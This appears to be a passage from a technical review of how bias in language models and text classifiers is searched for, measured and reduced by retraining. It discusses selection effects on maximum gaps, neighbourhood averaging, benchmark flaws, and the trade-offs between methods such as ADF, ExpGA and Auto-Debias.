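| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.24 |

The model is the same in every row, so a reported gap of 0.24 means little without the number of candidates tried. A tester can't compare two models by their largest gaps unless both searches tried the same number. A guided search reaches large gaps with fewer candidates than the table shows, because it concentrates on promising edits.

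The largest gap a search finds may shrink on a second measurement. Suppose random variation between runs of a chatbot has a standard deviation of 0.04, and lasting differences between sentences have a standard deviation of 0.03. The combined standard deviation is 0.05, since 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.05². On average, only 0.03² / 0.05², or 36%, of the winning sentence's gap comes from the sentence itself, so a winner that scored 0.16 will score about 0.06 when the tester runs it again. Only the new runs should count, because the search favors sentences whose scores were raised by chance in the old ones.

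A classifier that always returns the same probabilities for the same input will give 0.16 again. The gap is real for that sentence, but it isn't evidence of a general bias, since this model has none. The tester can check for a general bias by scoring a random sample of the permitted edits, which gives the average gap and shows how unusual the selected edit is. Another check is to keep the words the search selected and change the rest, using names and inputs that were not used in the search. Tripathy and Buckmann's two most effective mortgage instructions passed that test.

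It also helps to keep the sign of the gap and search in both directions. With 1,000 candidates, the even-handed model has extremes of about 0.16 in each direction. A model that leans towards men by 0.05 has extremes of 0.21 in favour of men and 0.11 in favour of women, and half the difference between them is the lean. A search on the absolute gap would return similar values for the two models, about 0.17 and 0.21. The plain average of 1,000 random candidates measures a lean about eight times as precisely as the signed extremes do.

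Averaging absolute gaps causes a milder version of the same problem. The even-handed model's average absolute gap is 0.04, although its average gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common measures of differences between groups are too high for this reason, and show by simulation that others are too. In one simulation, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups and is tested on 50 people from each. Chance alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so the highest and lowest are typically about 28 points apart.

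They repeated this simulation 1,000 times and computed an ordinary 95% interval for the variance between groups each time. None of the intervals contained the true value, zero. Their correction starts from

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

and subtracts a further amount for the noise that resampling adds when a tester computes the interval. After both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. On real census data, an income classifier's true positive rate seemed to differ between races and between age groups, but after correction Lum, Zhang and Bower could no longer rule out that there was no difference. A bias tester can do something similar by subtracting the variance between repeated runs from the average squared gap.

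### One swap in a neighbouring sentence

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use maximisation in one half and averaging in the other, so their results show what each method can establish. In the first half, which is about synonyms, a model can keep its label through every synonym swap in the test sentences and still change it after a swap in a sentence that differs from one of them by a word or two. The paper calls a model second-order robust if no such failure turns up near the test set.

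The program builds a sentence's neighbourhood by replacing each word in turn with up to 20 suggestions from the masked language model DistilBERT. The resulting sentences are the neighbours at distance one. Repeating the process on them until up to k words have changed gives the neighbours at distance k.

A 20-word sentence has at most 400 neighbours at distance one. At distance two the limit is already near 160,000, so for larger distances the program uses beam search. It first picks a pair of synonyms, one of which appears in the sentence, by running the classifier on each word alone and choosing the pair with the most different scores. It then generates neighbours for up to six rounds and stops when the synonym swap changes a label. Until then, it keeps the 20 sentences with the lowest value of

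L = −log(1 − f_min) − log(f_max)

Here f_min and f_max are the lower and higher of the two probabilities that the classifier gives before and after the swap. L is small when one is near 0 and the other near 1. Minimising L is similar to maximising the gap between them, but not identical. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.60 give an L of 1.22, while 0.70 and 0.97 give 1.23, so the search ranks the first pair higher although its gap is only a third as large. This suits a search for changed labels, because the first pair is nearer the boundary, but a search for large gaps should use the gap itself.

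One of the classifiers rated "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" 99% negative, and 97% negative with "somber" in place of "bleak". After the program changed "desperate" to "mysterious", the classifier rated the "bleak" version 80% negative and the "somber" version 79% positive.

Against BERT-base, the search found such a neighbour for 98.7% of 872 film-review sentences, changing 1.4 words on average. Two ordinary attacks, which try to change the label of the test sentence itself, succeeded for 41.0% and 61.5%. In a sample of 100 successes, human judges rated the original sentences 3.87 out of 5 for naturalness and the new ones 3.63. But the judges did not find the same sentiment after the swap in 29% of the new sentences, so the classifier may have had some reason to change its answer there.

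The 98.7% figure is the share of sentences with at least one neighbour in which the swap changes BERT's label, not the share of inputs on which BERT fails. BERT could handle the swap correctly in 99% of neighbours and still produce almost this result. If each neighbour independently had a 1% chance of failure, a sentence with 400 neighbours would have a 98% chance of at least one failure.

A random baseline gives some idea of how rare the bad neighbours are. On four classifiers trained to resist synonym swaps, replacing up to six words at random found a failure for 15.2% to 25.1% of sentences. Beam search found one for 77.5% to 96.2%, so the guidance clearly helps. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of random attempts per sentence, so we can't use the baseline to estimate what share of neighbours are bad.

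### Averaging over the neighbourhood

For bias, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues dropped the maximum and defined

B(p, k) = average of F(x; p) over all x in N(k)

where N(k) contains every sentence within k replaced words of a test sentence, and F is the counterfactual gap for the pair of protected words p. They write p with the male word first, so a positive B means that the classifier, here a small LSTM, rates sentences as more positive with the female word. One strange sentence among thousands hardly affects B, whereas a maximum would consist of nothing else.

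To see whether B could reveal a hidden lean, they kept only the 34 test sentences with an absolute gap below 0.005, where a plain swap test finds almost nothing. Replacing up to three words in these sentences produced 2,317,635 sentences (at this distance they used a random sample). B was now noticeably positive for most pairs of words. The unfiltered test set leaned the same way for most pairs, which is good evidence that the average had recovered a real tendency.

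The average gap for "actor" and "actress" even changed sign, from slightly negative over the only two sentences for this pair in the filtered set to positive over their 141,780 neighbours. One of the two sentences describes a weak plot and "a lead actor who is out of their depth", and the classifier rated it about 95% negative with either word. When the ending became "who operates regardless of their depth", the rating was 70% negative for the actor and 52% for the actress. Ratings close to 100% leave little room for a gap, so part of the explanation is probably that the edits produced sentences with less extreme ratings.

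The 141,780 sentences are still variants of two reviews and share most of their words. Averaging over them removes the chance effects of individual words, but not the effects of anything peculiar to those two reviews. For this pair alone, I would treat the evidence as closer to two observations than to 141,780.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the neighbourhood adds no bias of its own. DistilBERT may well put stereotyped words such as "doctor" near "he", which affects the classifier's rating of the sentence. But both versions of the sentence contain "doctor", and B uses only the difference between their ratings. The program builds the neighbourhood without information about the classifier's objective, which would make it hard for the program to push the two ratings apart. A search that maximises the gap has that information and keeps sentences because their two ratings differ, so the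 average gap of the sentences it keeps is too high by design.

This argument rules out selection on the gap, but B still depends on which contexts DistilBERT supplies. Suppose a classifier's gap is +0.10 in sentences about medicine and −0.05 in all others. B is then +0.04 if 60% of the neighbours are about medicine, but −0.02 if only 20% are. The seeds all contain the male word, so the contexts may be ones that DistilBERT associates with men. Building a second neighbourhood from sentences with the female word would show whether this affects B.

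### When the worst case is the right question

Some claims about a model cover every input, so one valid counterexample refutes them. If a bank states that its model never changes a decision because of an applicant's race, an auditor can disprove this with one pair of applications that differ only in race but get different decisions. The number of candidates the search tried doesn't matter, as long as the result repeats on a second run.

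The worst case also matters when somebody can choose the input. A lender writes one set of instructions and applies it to every applicant, so a harmful wording affects all of them, however rare it is among possible wordings. The mortgage search therefore rightly maximised over instructions and averaged over applicants. The average describes the treatment of applicants because they don't choose the wording.

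Rare failures can happen often when a model handles many requests. If one request in a million triggers a seriously unequal answer, a service with 100 million requests a day will give about 100 such answers daily. Applying this argument to an input found by search requires an estimate of the failure rate, which a search for the highest bias score doesn't provide. The input must also be one that real users might write.

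### Whether a bias score predicts behaviour

An average can be precise and still measure something other than the intended bias. In the same experiments, replacing "gay" with "straight" made the classifier's ratings more negative. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues traced this to the training reviews, where "straight" appeared in 71 negative sentences and 18 positive ones, often in the phrase "straight to video". The gap therefore came from a phrase about bad films and had little to do with attitudes to straight people.

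Researchers often divide bias scores into intrinsic ones, which describe the model itself, and extrinsic ones, which describe how it performs a task, but they don't always agree on which tests are which. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2023) classes tests with hidden words as extrinsic, while some other researchers treat them as intrinsic. A more useful question is whether a score from one setting predicts unequal treatment in another.

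In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether scores on WEAT, an association test for word embeddings, correlate with bias in systems that use the embeddings. They altered embeddings to make them more or less biased and trained a separate system on each version. The systems resolved pronouns or detected hate speech, in English and Spanish. They then compared each version's WEAT score with its system's differences in precision and recall between groups. No correlation held across all the conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for English pronoun resolution with one of the two types of embedding. For English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT score and the difference in recall was positive when they altered the finished embeddings and negative when they altered the training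 text.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), a later re-analysis, suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the words used in WEAT and those in the task. When the WEAT words came from the task's own test sentences, the correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's F1 score differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports the reverse experiment, in which a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic score came from a different data set than the task.

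The best evidence of a strong link in prompted language models comes from *Bias after Prompting*, by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025). They argue that earlier studies found weak links because they used different measures on the two sides of the comparison. They used one measure throughout, the difference in how often a model associates male and female pronouns with an occupation, and computed it from both the model's plain continuation of a sentence and its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations and four models, the two sets of values had correlations of at least 0.94. On questions about other groups, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

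These correlations compare a model's answers to the same sentences in two formats, so they show that the preferences persist under prompting, but not that they carry over to hiring or lending. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. The average absolute bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 21.96% to 9.88% with a simple prompt, while the occupations kept nearly the same order. The published results for the simple prompt list identical figures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in all eight columns, so one of these rows is probably a copying error.

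The link is much weaker when the task changes. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compares what it calls trick tests with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for English learners. One trick test, which is close to the masked-pronoun score, gives the model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compares the total probabilities of male and female next words. Of three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all the trick tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks. A size picked at random would average three.

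The study is small and its models are now old, and results on the realistic tasks also conflicted with one another. Its absolute measure has the noise problem described earlier in this section. With 30 stories per occupation, a model that chose men and women with equal probability would average about 0.15 instead of zero. Still, the conflict between tasks suggests that no general-purpose score would have picked the right model for all of them.

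In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) repeated the comparison with eight recent models, using Chilean surnames. For each surname, a model had to divide 100 points among schools or universities of different status. Most models gave many more points to high-status institutions for surnames from the Chilean elite than for common surnames. The difference ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Rare surnames without elite associations, used as a control, did not produce the same effect.

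The models also scored 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the surname changed between versions of a candidate. In five models, including Gemini, the data ruled out an average difference of more than 0.10 standard deviations. None of the other three showed a clear advantage for elite surnames. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision gap was 0.201.

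That correlation is very uncertain. With eight data points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, and there was little to predict because nearly all the decision gaps were close to zero. The result for Gemini doesn't depend on the correlation, though. A search for the surnames with the strongest status associations would return large scores for a model that, on average, barely uses them in its decisions. Comparing named candidates with anonymous ones would also mislead a tester. Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to candidates with any surname, elite or not, so that comparison would pick up a reaction to names in general.

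Changing the score and measuring how behaviour changes gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment or credit risk, and 23 of 27 measures of fairness improved. This suggests that the associations affect decisions, but the effects were mostly small. In Llama 3.1, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.560 to 0.059, while the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions on the employment data fell only from 0.051 to 0.045. On the credit data, that difference rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

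Better internal measures may predict behaviour more closely. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compares the internal states of two models on fixed sentences, and reports a correlation with behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks it covers. The most consistent pattern in these studies so far is that a score predicts behaviour best when it is measured with the same words and nearly the same task as that behaviour, so an auditor of loan decisions should search using a score measured on loan decisions.

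### Flaws that a search finds first

The test sentences can be at fault as well. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four standard sets of sentence pairs. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more probable than alternatives, while WinoBias and Winogender test whether it links pronouns to the right people. Four of the researchers checked about 100 pairs from each part for problems, from spelling mistakes to pairs that express no stereotype at all:

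| Set of pairs | No problem found | None beyond basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, following sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The standard is strict because any one problem disqualifies a pair, but the right-hand column doesn't count basic errors such as typos, and most of its figures are still low. Benchmark design remains a concern for newer tests. Abdullah X cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found recurring weaknesses in how they define and score what they are meant to measure.

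Errors from flawed pairs in these sets may partly cancel out in an average, since a flawed pair could be as likely to make a model look fair as biased, but this offers no protection in a search. CrowS-Pairs contains the pair "Vince was poor so he had very little money" and the same sentence with "rich". Any competent model will assign the second a much lower probability because it makes no sense. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pairs are like this and have gaps of 0.80, while no sound pair has a gap above 0.20. The ten flawed pairs add only 0.008 to the average, but they take the first ten places when the pairs are ranked by gap.

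A search that edits sentences can also create such flaws, and a more effective search will find more of them. The masked-pronoun score has the same weakness, since its highest values can come from blanks where neither pronoun fits. In each case, the search raises the score in whatever way is easiest, and a mistake in the score is often easier to exploit than a bias in the model.

Training can exploit a flawed objective just as well as search can. For comparison, Arzaghi and colleagues trained the same models with a simpler objective, which lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer and raised that of the other, with no term to stop them at one half. In Google's Gemma 2, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 0.807 to 0.000, and that of the opposite answer rose to 1.000. This left a larger gap than before, in the other direction.

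A tester can catch many of these errors by checking each result with a measure the search did not use. The best measure is usually the decision the model will actually make. If a search returns a surname that Gemini links strongly to elite schools, the tester can put that surname on several job applications and see whether their scores change.

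## Retraining on the inputs that the search finds

A developer can use the results of a bias search as training data. The program finds inputs with a high bias score, the developer retrains the model to treat the two members of each pair alike, and a second search shows whether high scores have become harder to find. If θ stands for the model's weights, the aim is to

minimise over θ the largest B(x; θ) that a search can find

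Retraining on the inputs that the search finds is adversarial training with a bias score in place of the error. Guo and colleagues point out this resemblance for Auto-Debias. Retraining also changes which inputs score highest, so fixing the model's behavior on the old ones guarantees little about the new ones. In principle the developer should repeat the search and retraining until the search finds no more biased inputs, but the experiments with ADF, ExpGA and Auto-Debias each retrained only once.

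### What the training needs from the label

In the invented staff-review example, the classifier gave "The engineer insisted she would lead the project" a 0.46 probability of "promote" and the "he" version 0.75. The developer can add both sentences to the training data with the same label, but needs to know which label is correct. Labeling both "promote" raises the lower score to match the higher one. Giving both the opposite label also closes the gap, but it teaches the model to turn down good engineers of either sex.

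The developer can instead penalise the gap itself, as Garg and colleagues did with their toxicity classifier:

loss = error on labelled text + λ|F(x; p)|

The number λ sets how much the gap counts. Like the search, the penalty needs no label for the edited sentence, as long as both versions should get the same answer. But it depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it is the same whether both are 0.46 or both are 0.75. Only the error on other, labelled text moves the scores towards the correct answer.

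### ADF and certified training

Zhang and colleagues took a random 5% of the discriminatory inputs that ADF had generated from the training comments, added them to the training data and retrained their toxicity classifiers. They tested the retrained classifiers on discriminatory inputs that ADF had generated from a separate set of comments, an average of 155,690 for each combination of classifier and protected attribute. After retraining, an average of 60.2% of these inputs were no longer discriminatory. This average covers 16 tests, each repeated five times, with results ranging from 40.4% to 72.4%.

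Researchers have compared retraining on the inputs that a search finds with certified training, which doesn't need a search. For each labelled text, certified training calculates an upper limit on the model's error under any of the listed word swaps, then trains the model to lower that limit. If the limit is low enough, it proves that no listed swap can change the model's prediction. The calculation overestimates the worst case to stay manageable, so a text can lack a proof even if every swap is harmless. The method needs the correct label of the original text and assumes that the label stays correct after every listed swap.

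Certified training repaired 61.0% of the test inputs, almost the same share, but the averages conceal a difference between the two types of network:

| Classifier | Retraining on ADF's inputs | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (average of 8 tests) | 65.7% | 58.4% |
| GRU (average of 8 tests) | 54.8% | 63.5% |
| All 16 tests | 60.2% | 61.0% |

Certified training covers all the protected words in one run, while a search also measures the original bias. If the developer only wants to repair the model, neither method is clearly better.

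The test inputs came from the same generator as the training inputs, with the same lists of protected words and the same rule for choosing replacements. The 60.2% therefore doesn't show that the retrained classifiers would hold up against a different search, such as ExpGA. A small supplementary experiment suggests that the repair carries over between closely related searches. In two of the 16 cases, Zhang and colleagues also retrained on discriminatory inputs from other methods, while the test inputs still came from the cheaper version of ADF:

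| Source of the training inputs | Wikipedia, LSTM, race | Jigsaw, GRU, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| ASC (ordinary attack) | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| ADF, cheaper version | 64.2% | 56.6% |
| HotFlip (ordinary attack) | 66.3% | 61.7% |
| ADF, HotFlip version | 67.5% | 62.0% |

Retraining on inputs from the HotFlip methods repaired more of the test set than retraining on inputs from the generator that produced the test set. The pair objective changed the result by only −0.5 to +1.2 points, so a developer who wants training data could apparently get nearly the same repair by running an ordinary attack and keeping the discriminatory inputs it finds.

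Another useful control would have been to retrain the same network on only the original comments, from a different random start. The original classifier failed on every test input, and many of these inputs probably lie close to the boundary between the labels. Retraining would move that boundary slightly, so some test inputs would stop being discriminatory without any repair, while other inputs would become discriminatory. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, so part of both the 60.2% and the 61.0% may have nothing to do with the added inputs.

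### ExpGA and the second search

Fan and colleagues ran the search again after retraining, which is a better test. On text, they retrained their CNN with half of the discriminatory inputs that ExpGA had found, relabelled, and kept the other half for testing:

| Reviews and protected attribute | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Held-out inputs still discriminatory | Search success rate | Seconds per find |
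|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, gender | 87.55% → 86.24% | 0.67% | 5.60% → 0.48% | 16 → 211 |
| IMDB, country | 87.55% → 85.70% | 0% | 1.46% → 0.45% | 119 → 334 |
| SST, gender | 79.50% → 78.82% | 0% | 2.29% → 1.16% | 15 → 108 |
| SST, country | 79.50% → 77.70% | 5.7% | 5.40% → 0.31% | 5 → 577 |

Over all ten tests, including six on tables of personal data, retraining repaired about 97% of the held-out inputs, and the search's success rate fell by 56% on average. On text alone, it fell by 76%. In the last row, about three hours of searching produced only 18 discriminatory inputs.

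In the row for SST and gender, retraining repaired every held-out input, but the second search still succeeded half as often as the first. ExpGA derives many variants from a single review, so the two halves probably contain near-copies of each other, and a model can pass the held-out test by learning about those particular reviews. The second search is a stricter test because it looks for whatever failures remain, though it uses the same method, word graph and pairs of protected words as the first. Fan and colleagues say they don't claim to have removed the fairness problem at its root.

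Accuracy on text fell in all four tests, by 0.7 to 1.9 points (7 to 19 more wrong labels per 1,000 reviews), though the researchers also describe it as nearly unchanged. Some of the drop may be due to chance. If not, it is a noticeable loss in exchange for repairing failures that even a deliberate search found in at most 5.6% of its candidates.

### The second step of Auto-Debias

Auto-Debias applies the same idea to a masked language model, without labels. Once the beam search has collected its prompts, the program fine-tunes the model to complete them alike for men and women. The loss for one prompt is

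loss(prompt) = sum over all pairs of group words of JSD(P, Q)

with P and Q defined as in the search. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the prompts.

The method assumes that the group word should make no difference to any word on the stereotype list. Nobody checks this for each prompt, so the assumption depends on how well the list was chosen. Guo and colleagues warn that a careless choice of words could break desirable connections between groups and attributes. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that Christians are more likely than followers of other religions to be in a church. Losing this association would make a model less accurate without making it fairer.

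Guo and colleagues measured the result with SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which applies WEAT to the embeddings of nearly empty sentences. The usual score is an effect size:

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here s is WEAT's association for a single target, as defined earlier, and 0 means no difference. Six SEAT tests cover gender, pairing male and female names or terms with career and family, or with mathematics, science and art. The table gives the average absolute effect size over the six tests, next to the results that Shi and colleagues report for the General Phrase Debiaser, which fine-tunes on multi-word stereotypes:

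| Model | Auto-Debias | General Phrase Debiaser |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 → 0.14 | 0.35 → 0.12 |
| ALBERT | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 → 0.20 | not tested |
| DistilBERT | not tested | 0.79 → 0.52 |

Both methods lower the scores a good deal. Only the BERT row allows a direct comparison, because the ALBERT models started from very different scores. Shi and colleagues list Auto-Debias at 0.20 on BERT, while Guo and colleagues report 0.14. That difference is larger than the difference between the two methods when each is scored by its own developers. For race, where Guo and colleagues used five other SEAT tests, Auto-Debias lowered BERT's average only from 0.23 to 0.18, and one of the five effects grew from 0.10 to 0.25 in size.

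Shi and colleagues attribute their results partly to a narrower loss, saying that theirs covers only stereotypical phrases while Auto-Debias adjusts the whole vocabulary. But Guo and colleagues' formula for the Auto-Debias loss is already restricted to a list of stereotype words. A simpler explanation is that the General Phrase Debiaser trains on career, mathematics, art and science, the same topics the six tests cover, and selects its phrases with SEAT's sentence templates.

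Both teams used GLUE, a set of nine tasks such as judging grammar and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, to check whether retraining had harmed the models' general language ability. Most scores moved by 0.02 or less. The clearest losses were in judging grammar, where RoBERTa's score fell from 0.52 to 0.46 after Auto-Debias and BERT's from 0.59 to 0.56 after the General Phrase Debiaser. Guo and colleagues suggest that changing the probabilities of words in ungrammatical prompts may make the model worse at grammar.

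### Harm to the groups meant to benefit

A gap closes if the worse-treated group does better, and also if the other group does worse, or if both do worse by different amounts. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, tested for this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They measured the true positive rate, the share of people in a profession whom the classifier correctly places there, for women and for men. The gap is the root mean square of the differences between the sexes across 28 professions:

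| Method | Gap | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.65 | 80.58% | 78.70% |
| Equality of opportunity | 11.98 | 73.35% | 71.41% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 12.11 | 78.90% | 76.77% |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 14.15 | 80.56% | 78.51% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 15.61 | 80.57% | 78.67% |

The first method in the table after "None" aims to equalise true positive rates between groups. It cut the gap by almost a quarter, but did so by making the classifier about seven points worse for everybody. A female surgeon would then be closer to equal treatment but less likely to see an advertisement for a surgeon's job. The averages also don't show that three of the four methods widened the gap in 39% of the professions.

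None of the four methods uses a search. The closest to retraining on discriminatory inputs is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of texts to the training data. Women lost 0.02 points and men lost 0.19 with this method, so training on pairs doesn't necessarily cause serious harm, though it also narrowed the gap much less. The retraining results for ADF and ExpGA don't include accuracy for each group. A developer who uses either method should measure that accuracy, particularly when training with a penalty, because lowering both scores can satisfy the penalty.

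### Loss of ability

GLUE may understate the damage to a model because BERT-type models receive further training on each task before the test, which could restore what debiasing removed. StereoSet provides a more direct check. It offers the model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless completion. The language-modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped completion to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A third score, ICAT, combines them:

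ICAT = language-modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model that picked at random would get the ideal stereotype score of 50, but its language-modelling score would also be only about 50. Damaging a model can therefore make it look fair on the stereotype score.

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, found signs of this in Auto-Debias. BERT debiased with Auto-Debias had a good stereotype score of 53.16, but its language-modelling score was only 63.71 and its ICAT was 59.7. BERT fine-tuned without debiasing had an ICAT of 68.4. Guo and colleagues had themselves written that more training steps and more prompts can bring SEAT very close to 0 but reduce the model's language ability.

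Other training methods avoid most of this loss. In the same comparison, three of them had language-modelling scores of about 85 and stereotype scores between 52 and 55. One was RobustDebias itself, which trains the model to predict hidden words and gives extra weight to the groups of sentences on which it does worst. The Auto-Debias objective has no term for good predictions, so the model can make the completions equal by making them all worse. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that most of its baselines also lowered the language-modelling score along with bias, and presents an unlearning method that keeps the score up.

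Lan and colleagues also found that BERT's average GLUE score fell from 79.24 to 77.42 after Auto-Debias. Nearly all of the drop comes from one task, where accuracy fell from 56.34% to 40.85%, or from 40 to 29 correct answers out of 71. The average on the other eight tasks fell by only 0.1 points, so the lower overall score is weak evidence that Auto-Debias damaged the model.

### Bias hidden from the metric

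Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that debiasing methods for word embeddings hide gender bias without removing it. Search-based training could also hide bias this way, because the developer chooses the score that the training lowers and often tests the model with a similar one.

The published scores for Auto-Debias on BERT vary enough to make the concern serious. The average SEAT score for gender after debiasing is 0.14 according to Guo and colleagues, 0.31 according to Gandhi and colleagues, and 0.671 according to Lan and colleagues, a slight increase from the 0.621 they measured before debiasing. On the race questions of CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal, Gandhi and colleagues report 47.51, while Lan and colleagues report 65.05, up from 58.12 for the original BERT. The teams evidently ran the tests differently, but a method that had removed the bias should score well in every version.

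SEAT can also miss an effect on behaviour. Lan and colleagues included a 2021 method that adjusts the model's word probabilities as it generates text, without changing its weights. The method's SEAT scores are necessarily identical to those of plain BERT, because SEAT uses only the embeddings. On CrowS-Pairs, which uses the model's probabilities, the method lowered the gender score from 58.01 to 52.29.

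Changing the question's format can bring back a bias that training seemed to have reduced. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge traits from texts in different dialects. Fine-tuning reduced the average bias when the model rated one text at a time. When it compared two texts, the results were inconsistent, and the bias grew for traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

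Some evidence suggests that debiasing can be more than cosmetic. Lan and colleagues used their method, HEIMAT, to debias BERT only for gender and race, then tested it on seven other categories of CrowS-Pairs. The scores moved closer to 50 in five of them, including religion and sexual orientation, which a purely cosmetic change would probably not cause. The scores for nationality and age moved further from 50, with the distance for age growing from 5 to 13 points.

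A developer can test for hidden bias by searching the retrained model again with a different score and different word lists. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tried the other team's kind of search on their retrained text classifiers.

### Against methods that leave the weights unchanged

Retraining now has alternatives that change only the prompt or the model's activity while it runs. Lin and colleagues compared several on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Prefix prompting tells the model not to rely on the biased attribute. Self-debiasing asks it to check its first answer for bias and then answer again. Their own method, backward attribution, finds the neurons that contribute most to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between groups and holds their activations at a fixed value. Auto-Debias uses the same bias score to find prompts.

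| Method | StereoSet gender (ideal 50) | BBQ, answer unknown | BBQ, answer given | WinoBias gap (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 54.5% | 91.2% | 25.3 |
| Auto-Debias | 79.7 | 54.6% | 91.1% | 23.0 |
| Prefix prompting | 81.9 | 75.1% | 86.1% | 16.2 |
| Self-debiasing | 78.0 | 87.7% | 73.0% | 71.2 |
| Backward attribution | 69.8 | 74.5% | 89.0% | 1.0 |

The BBQ columns show accuracy on questions whose text leaves the answer open and on questions whose text settles it. The WinoBias gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model picks the stereotyped pronoun and how often it picks the opposite one.

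Auto-Debias did little to reduce bias here. Its StereoSet scores were slightly worse than the original model's in three of four categories and much worse for religion, at 70.1 instead of 56.9. On the smaller Llama 3.2, it changed scores by only a few points in either direction. Backward attribution did best overall, but its developers ran the test themselves, so that result calls for caution. They had less reason to favour prompting over Auto-Debias, and prompting did clearly better on the open BBQ questions.

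Prompting has drawbacks too. Both prompting methods made the model choose "unknown" more often even when the text gave the answer, and self-debiasing lost 18 points as a result. Lin and colleagues add that repeated rewriting lengthens the conversation and makes each answer more expensive. *Self-Debias* (2026) trains models to correct themselves. Asking models without this training to do so lowered their average scores on fairness and reasoning tests by 6.7 to 13.5 points. After the training, self-correction raised the average from 81.7 to 82.1. The dialect study found that prompting sometimes reduced bias more than fine-tuning, but its effect depended heavily on the wording. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) argues for fine-tuning because methods applied at run time are often specific to one model or task.

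Auto-Debias may do poorly on Llama more because of its prompts than its loss. HEIMAT minimises the same divergence but has no beam search. A language model writes ordinary sentences from six templates, and the program swaps in group words taken from the tested model's most likely answers. HEIMAT lowered Llama 2's StereoSet gender score from 70.6 to 55.5, while the 2021 method that adjusts word probabilities lowered it only to 60.0. HEIMAT took half an hour, compared with 20 hours for Auto-Debias. These are again the developers' own figures, but they suggest that readable prompts with a moderate bias score may make better training data than nonsense prompts that maximise the score.

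Many users rent a model through an interface and so can't retrain it. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses this situation by using a second model to score candidates while the first one writes, without access to the first model's weights or probabilities. These users can still run a bias search to find test cases and use them to check whether their instructions or filters work.
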